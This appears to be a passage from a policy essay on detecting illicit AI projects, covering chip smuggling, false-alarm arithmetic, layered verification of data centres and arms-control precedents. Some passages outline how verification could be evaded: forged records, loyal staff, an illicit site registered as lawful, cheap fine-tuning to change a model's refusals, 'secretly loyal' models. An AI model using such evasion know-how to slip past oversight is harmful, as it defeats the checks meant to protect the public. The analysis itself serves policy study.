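Barnett's count probably understates how much computing power the research used. Publications seldom describe every failed experiment, and he could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers under a strict limit would use their chips more carefully. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

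The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also been growing, by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Barnett expects that if this growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A project of that size would be a large enough customer of a chip seller or cloud company to justify inquiries, although satellite images would still be unlikely to help identify it.

Invisible research matters most for covert state projects and for any ban on research. A criminal group has little need to invent new methods when it can alter an open-weight model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), by a common rule of thumb. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it further on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 long books, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, less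 than a millionth as many. Eight H100s could do those operations in under half an hour.

This example is more representative of changes to a model's style, or to which requests it refuses, than of training in difficult new skills. Barnett notes that work on a model after its main training generally uses much less computing power, but that developers are spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Turning a weak model into an expert hacker might take a great deal of this practice. Even so, the original developer has already done most of the computation, and someone who downloads the resulting model does not repeat it, so it cannot be detected again.

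As training comes to need less computing power, more work also falls below any fixed threshold. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would, in just over two years, take fewer than 10²⁵, the European threshold for heavier duties. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took on inferior chips, and performed no better.

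To keep covering the same abilities, legislators would have to cut a threshold by about two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 240 times lower and would cover many more honest developers. Whether they should do this depends on the kind of danger. Last year's hacking model may be less dangerous now if defenders have repaired the weaknesses it could exploit. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be about as harmful in 2030 as in 2026, unless medicine had improved.

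### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

Satellites are little use for detecting medium-sized projects, so authorities might track AI chips instead. American export controls are a practical test of how well this works. Since 2022 the US government has had a strong reason to know where the most advanced AI chips go, and only a few companies make them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It would also exceed China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at a little over 460,000.

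Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100 equivalents. That is about 45% of the total if the median is right, but only 19% if the top of the range is right. Most of the uncertainty lies above the median because the total can hardly be much lower than the amount already traced.

Earlier figures were even less precise. *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, reported an estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range was so wide partly because the office responsible for the controls lacked money. According to CNAS, its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as it took on more work. The figures therefore reflect how well an underfunded agency tracked chips, and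 a better-funded one might do better.

Trade records can reveal smuggling that nobody saw. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs offices may value or classify the same goods differently, so the gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total.

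Prosecutors have nevertheless brought some large cases. On 1 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a small computer company (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) names him as Greg Lui and says he allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. The evidence includes bank records, a packing list and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone to China.

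The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, about two years before the charges. DeepSeek trained its model in under two months, so a malicious developer could have finished training long before any arrest.

A larger case began in March. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports charges against three people over $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. One of them, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. In September, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of newer Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Although these are only accusations, they show that large transactions leave documents for investigators to find.

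Smuggled chips are in some ways harder to detect than a malicious AI project would be. Once the chips are in China, American officials cannot search the buildings, and the Chinese authorities have little reason to help them. Police could do more about a suspicious purchase in their own country. In other ways smuggled chips are easier to detect. A malicious developer in a country where the chips are legal crosses no border and leaves no false customs papers. Evidence that chips reached China also does not identify the project using them. And a system that can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips is unlikely to account for every group of eight.

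### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate signal produces many false alarms when illicit projects are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 data centres houses an illicit project, and a signal, perhaps unexplained electricity use, flags an illicit site 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones. On average, an analyst using it will flag 0.9 illicit sites and about 50 lawful ones, so the chance that a flagged site is illicit is only about 1.8% (0.9 / 50.85). A judge would be unlikely to grant a search warrant on that evidence alone.

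The analyst could add a second signal with the same accuracy, such as suspicious chip purchases, and investigate only sites that both signals flag. Both signals would flag the illicit site 81% of the time, but only 0.25% of the 999 lawful sites, or about 2.5 sites. The chance that a site with both flags is illicit would rise to about 24%, but the analyst would miss the illicit project 19% of the time instead of 10%.

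This improvement depends on the two signals being independent. High electricity use and large cooling units are a poor pair, because a lawful data centre that has one will usually have the other. If the second signal added no information to the first, the chance would stay at 1.8%. An informant's tip or a payment to an unknown chip dealer would add more, because it depends less on the size of the building.

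Requiring sites to register can help as much as adding a second signal. Suppose that 950 of the lawful sites register and the authorities confirm that they are lawful. This leaves 50 sites to examine, of which 49 are lawful. The first signal will wrongly flag about 2.5 of those 49, so the chance that a flagged site is illicit rises to about 27%, while the chance of catching the illicit site stays at 90%. Using both signals along with registration raises the chance that a flagged site is illicit to about 87%.

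Honest developers can therefore help expose a dishonest one simply by obeying a rule that the dishonest one ignores. This partly answers the objection that rules restrain only law-abiding people. It is also a reason to make registration binding, because if only half of the lawful sites registered voluntarily, the first signal would give a chance of just 3.5%.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the illicit site cannot register as lawful. Iraq hid part of its uranium programme at an inspected site, and a company with a hidden harmful aim could register as an ordinary business. Nobody would look at the site again once it was registered, so if it had a 50% chance of passing as lawful, the analyst's chance of catching it would fall from 90% to 45%, and a flagged site would be illicit only about 16% of the time.

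Registration also works much better for large data centres than for small machines. Suppose there are a million machines with eight advanced chips each, and 95% of their owners register. About 50,000 machines would still be unregistered, and a signal with the same error rate would wrongly flag about 2,500 of them.

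## Studies of how compliance could be verified

A register of data centres helps investigators only if someone can check whether the registered sites do what their owners claim. Verification also involves finding sites that owners don't declare. Most researchers who study verification have in mind a treaty in which rival states limit the training of advanced AI. No such treaty exists, so their conclusions come from technical reasoning, interviews with experts and comparisons with arms control, and nobody has tested them against a state that was trying to cheat.

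### Methods and the access they need

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) gave an early outline of ten methods, grouped by the cooperation they need. A state can use five of them without the suspected state's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, and data on electricity, customs and payments. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which work only if the host lets the inspectors in. The last two would require chip makers to build chips that report their location or send an alert when used for a forbidden purpose.

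Wasil and colleagues thought governments already had the experience to use most of the first group. Inspectors would first need agreed standards to check against, and the new chips would need much more research. Nvidia set a partial precedent with graphics cards that could detect when their owner was using them to mine a cryptocurrency. But millions of AI chips without such functions are already in use, and a treaty would also have to deal with those.

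No single method is reliable, so Wasil and colleagues pair each with others that make up for its weaknesses. For example, a whistleblower may be mistaken or lying, but can tell inspectors where to look, and the inspectors can check the claim. Combining methods is sensible, but they did not estimate how often any method or combination would succeed.

### Checking a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checks on smaller projects would intrude on many more people.

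Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a company declares a site with 20,000 H100s. It reports that for 90 days the chips did nothing but answer customers' questions. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, the site could have done about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. A sixth of its capacity would have been enough for a banned run. Inspectors need to check that the company did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that the company has no second site.

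Verification could start with counting the chips and installing cameras to show that nobody takes any away. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this needs no new technology. But a count does not show what the chips are doing, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks to find that out.

The first layer uses security features inside the chips. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each model. Inspectors would compare these records with the company's declaration. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing the data to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. However, a government that wanted to cheat might control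 the chip maker as well as the data centre. Commercial security features also have vulnerabilities, and Intel reported 55 in its own and AMD's versions in 2024.

In the second layer, devices called network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' requests, so the sample could reveal a false declaration. Both governments would have to examine the taps, because they could also be used for spying. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design and does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computing.

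Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method for a site like this one, limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. The connection would be fast enough for the chips to answer customers' requests but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. The two authors think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would not suit a site with permission to train models.

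The third layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with repeat calculations. Inspectors would pick random pieces of the declared work and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably genuine. A cheat might still prepare false records that pass, a problem researchers have not fully solved. The meters would then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site.

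Small errors in this accounting can add up. If 5% of the work at the 20,000-chip site remains unexplained, the gap is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days, which is well below the limit, but about 1.3 × 10²⁵ over a year, which is enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors would have to follow up small discrepancies early, even though most would probably be innocent.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so inspectors of a large project would have many people to talk to. These layers also protect the technical ones, because evading those requires somebody to tamper with the chips or meters, and a colleague may notice. But nobody knows how many staff would talk, and automation may leave projects with fewer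 staff.

The table sets out the layers. The last column draws partly on the combinations that Wasil and colleagues suggest.

| Layer | What it checks | Access needed | Does it exist? | What covers its weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chips | Which code and data produced each result | Secure chips and the chip maker's cooperation | In commercial versions, probably not secure against a state | Taps and sensors that both sides have examined |
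| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices inside the data centre | As designs | Repeat calculations |
| Sensors and repeat calculations | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for all computing | Sensors on site, trusted computers, and protected access to code and data | In parts | Chip records, which are more precise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | A safe way to contact staff | Yes, in other fields | Inspections that test the claim |
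| Interviews | Any breach that staff reveal, even by accident | Permission to question staff | Yes, in arms control | Intelligence that contradicts a false answer |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including undeclared sites | None from the suspected state | Yes | Inspections, whose results other states can see |

The six layers may offer less protection than six independent layers would. In an invented example where each layer has a 50% chance of catching a breach, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time. If loyal staff could defeat all three layers that rely on people, those three would count as one, and the figure would fall to 94%. With only those three in place, which is close to the position today, it would be 50%. The example illustrates how much the scheme depends on technical layers that nobody has finished building.

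In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special-purpose checking hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. The estimate is fairly cautious because it assumes that AI methods improve quickly and that the treaty covers even secret military and intelligence uses.

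Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. They agree that most of the technology needs years of research, but argue that physical access can often replace it. A government that lets inspectors stay in its data centres has less need for tamper-proof devices. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much access governments would accept, which engineers cannot settle. The reports do not independently confirm one another, since Scher contributed to the Oxford report and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and Baker and colleagues' paper.

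Little money has gone into closing the gap. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known design for off-chip devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

Better checks at declared sites give cheats more reason to work elsewhere. Baker and colleagues accept that a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will exploit that part. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to identify the weakest part by comparing eight proposals for AI agreements. They divided verification into monitoring declared chips, ensuring that new chips reach monitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first of these tasks to fail as projects become smaller.

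Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can mostly find sites with at least 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) if the owner doesn't try to hide them. The main evidence is a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and judging a chosen image is easier than searching a country, where false alarms would be common. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think nobody could rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

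Whether this is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements with limits on training. Two ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, one sets the limit at 10²⁵, and the strictest sets it at 10²⁴. On the same assumptions as before, a 90-day run would need about 320,000 H100s to reach the highest limit, 3,200 for the middle one and 320 for the lowest. Satellites would probably help enforce the highest limit, but not the other two.

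The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and several colleagues, which sets out the international halt to superhuman AI mentioned earlier. It would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, whereas the two drafts with the highest limits would require a licence at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost $480,000, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. These chips would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²², the level at which the draft requires a training run to be monitored.

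Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Developers can increasingly spread training over many sites, which weakens checks of individual sites. Chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

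Chips already in circulation are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site, but a site with a million chips would be one of the largest AI sites in the world. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where the chip is, as the smuggling cases showed.

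The main hope of finding hidden projects that satellites and chip records miss is information from people. Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five apply to declared chips, and three are ways to stop models or knowledge from spreading. Only eight are aimed at covert projects, and one of those, speeches by leaders telling staff to obey the treaty, is not strictly verification. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best means of finding covert projects.

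Whistleblower programmes can offer large rewards. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A covert AI project might never pay a penalty, so governments would have to fund the reward. Money may also matter less than safety to someone whose government can threaten their family, and Scher suggests offering asylum to the family as well. Both measures could encourage more people to speak out than did in past secret programmes, but neither helps a person who can't get a message out.

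Regular interviews could partly solve that problem, because researchers would meet an inspector without having to ask. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Interviewing 20,000 researchers for one hour a year each would take about a dozen full-time interviewers, not counting travel and preparation. The interviewers could ask what former colleagues are doing now, and might learn of a project that has no declared staff. This would work much less well against a criminal group, whose members may never have worked at an AI company.

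Some people would lie about compliance, so Scher suggests research into better lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that existing ones are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this research because governments could abuse the results. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be very useful to a police state, and the government that owned it might itself be a malicious developer.

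Police could also run sting operations, with officers posing as recruiters for a covert project or as buyers of unregistered chips. These might catch suppliers and specialists who would work for a gang or a sect, but they are less likely to expose a state that recruits from its own laboratories.

Inspecting declared sites can also help expose hidden ones. A covert team with few chips might develop a new method and then want a large data centre to train a full-sized model with it. Inspectors who review the code for large runs at declared sites may notice an unpublished method and ask where it came from. This check fails if the team has enough chips of its own or is content with a small model.

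Inspectors need to be able to enter a site that a tip identifies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. The draft agreement that Scher worked on copies this arrangement. But no state has demanded such an inspection under the convention, so there is little evidence of how well it would work against a government determined to resist.

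### Lessons from 33 treaties

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In this database, two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. These institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

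Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate. This has some precedent, but the treaties with many members used institutional inspectors slightly less than half the time. The figures also describe how governments designed their treaties, not how often inspectors caught cheating, so they cannot show which design works best.

All ten clauses in the database that protect satellites and other national technical means from interference, and all seven that ban concealment, came from two-party treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that the first American–Soviet nuclear treaties relied only on national technical means for verification. Rival states have therefore accepted being watched from a distance before they accepted inspectors. But those treaties limited large weapons that satellites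 could see, and only the biggest AI projects are comparable.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three ways AI differs from earlier subjects of arms control. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a model can do as well as check whether a forbidden object is present. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 rules for chemical weapons inspections still largely apply.

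Engineers' pay is the least serious of these problems. Paying 200 engineers $1 million a year each would cost an inspectorate $200 million a year, which a group of large states could afford. The other two are harder to solve, because money alone will not be enough to identify dangerous abilities or keep a treaty's definitions up to date.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits to investigate anything unusual. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse a powerful neighbour. This could solve a problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have the right to demand inspections of one another but have not used it. False alarms would be a problem too.

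### What weak detection implies for rules

Violations are hard to detect mainly in small projects, and the executives or governments behind the largest ones could do more harm than most gangs. Some people infer that rules are futile if nobody can reliably find those who break them, and McGinnis used a version of this argument in 2010 against a worldwide ban. Having no rules avoids the cost of inspectors, the surveillance of researchers and the exposure of trade secrets. But those behind the largest projects could then gather power with no outsider entitled to check on them, and police could act against smaller developers only under existing criminal law.

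Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the Oxford team all start from the opposite view, that states need verification before they will accept serious limits. This is convincing for a treaty between rivals, since neither wants to be the only one to stop, but less convincing for domestic law. Parliaments forbid fraud without being able to verify that nobody commits it, and a law against building AI for crime can still help police once they have a suspect. Waiting for perfect verification could also delay rules that existing methods could verify, such as a limit on the very largest sites.

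Full verification could detect covert state projects and executives who misuse a declared data centre. It might also help detect a secret loyalty in a model, since inspectors with reliable records of the training data could search for the material that created it, if they knew what to look for. It would not detect a gang that alters an open-weight model on a few chips. Baker and colleagues leave out such small projects, and a machine with eight H100s would fall below the monitoring threshold of 16 in the strictest draft.

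Verifying compliance could be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, nearly four times the cost of OpenAI's site in Abilene. Devices attached to existing chips should be cheaper, but the world might need millions of them.

Inspectors could also expose secrets. A company's model weights are valuable to thieves, and a military would be reluctant to show a rival how it uses AI. The proposed remedy is to run the tests on computers that both sides control and to release little more than a pass or fail result. This would protect the weights well if the computers were secure, but engineers have not yet achieved that security.

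Enforcement requires more surveillance if the rules apply to smaller numbers of chips. With a threshold of thousands of chips, inspectors would watch a limited number of companies. Some of Scher's mechanisms are much more intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and official review of papers before publication. He warns that officials could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk, because they don't require anyone to watch researchers who are doing nothing wrong.

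Verification could concentrate power too. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include "kill switches" that can disable chips remotely. Whoever controls the switch could shut down a rival's hospitals and businesses as well as its forbidden training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would make abuse harder but also let one party block action against an ally that was cheating.

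A third group would aim rules at suppliers and model releases, and prepare defences against the projects that get through. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, argues that hardware controls are unlikely to be enough to prevent misuse, because people can adapt existing models or use open ones. Baker and colleagues partly agree, because they expect that as chips and methods improve, nobody will be able to keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. In their view, verification at the frontier gives people time to understand new abilities and build defences before those abilities spread.

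Rules for chip suppliers would reach developers who need many new chips, including covert state projects and perhaps a rich sect. Such rules would involve watching a few companies rather than thousands of researchers, so they would expose fewer people's secrets. They would miss anyone who already has enough chips, and they would give the countries that control the supply a way to pressure everyone else.

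Rules on releasing models most directly address the risk from criminals and lone individuals, who mostly depend on models that others have trained. They would require developers to test models and hold back dangerous ones, as developers have promised to do, without surveillance of the people who might misuse them. But one careless developer in a country without the rule could still undo much of the benefit, and each withheld model leaves more power with the company that built it. The rules also would not address the risk from states that train their own models.

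Defences such as repairing software flaws and preparing for new diseases can reduce the harm from all of these developers, even those that nobody detects, and they need no access to anyone's data centre. Potential victims must pay for these defences, however, and some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Defences would also be a poor safeguard against a head of government who used a secretly loyal model to seize power, since that person might already control the army and the police.
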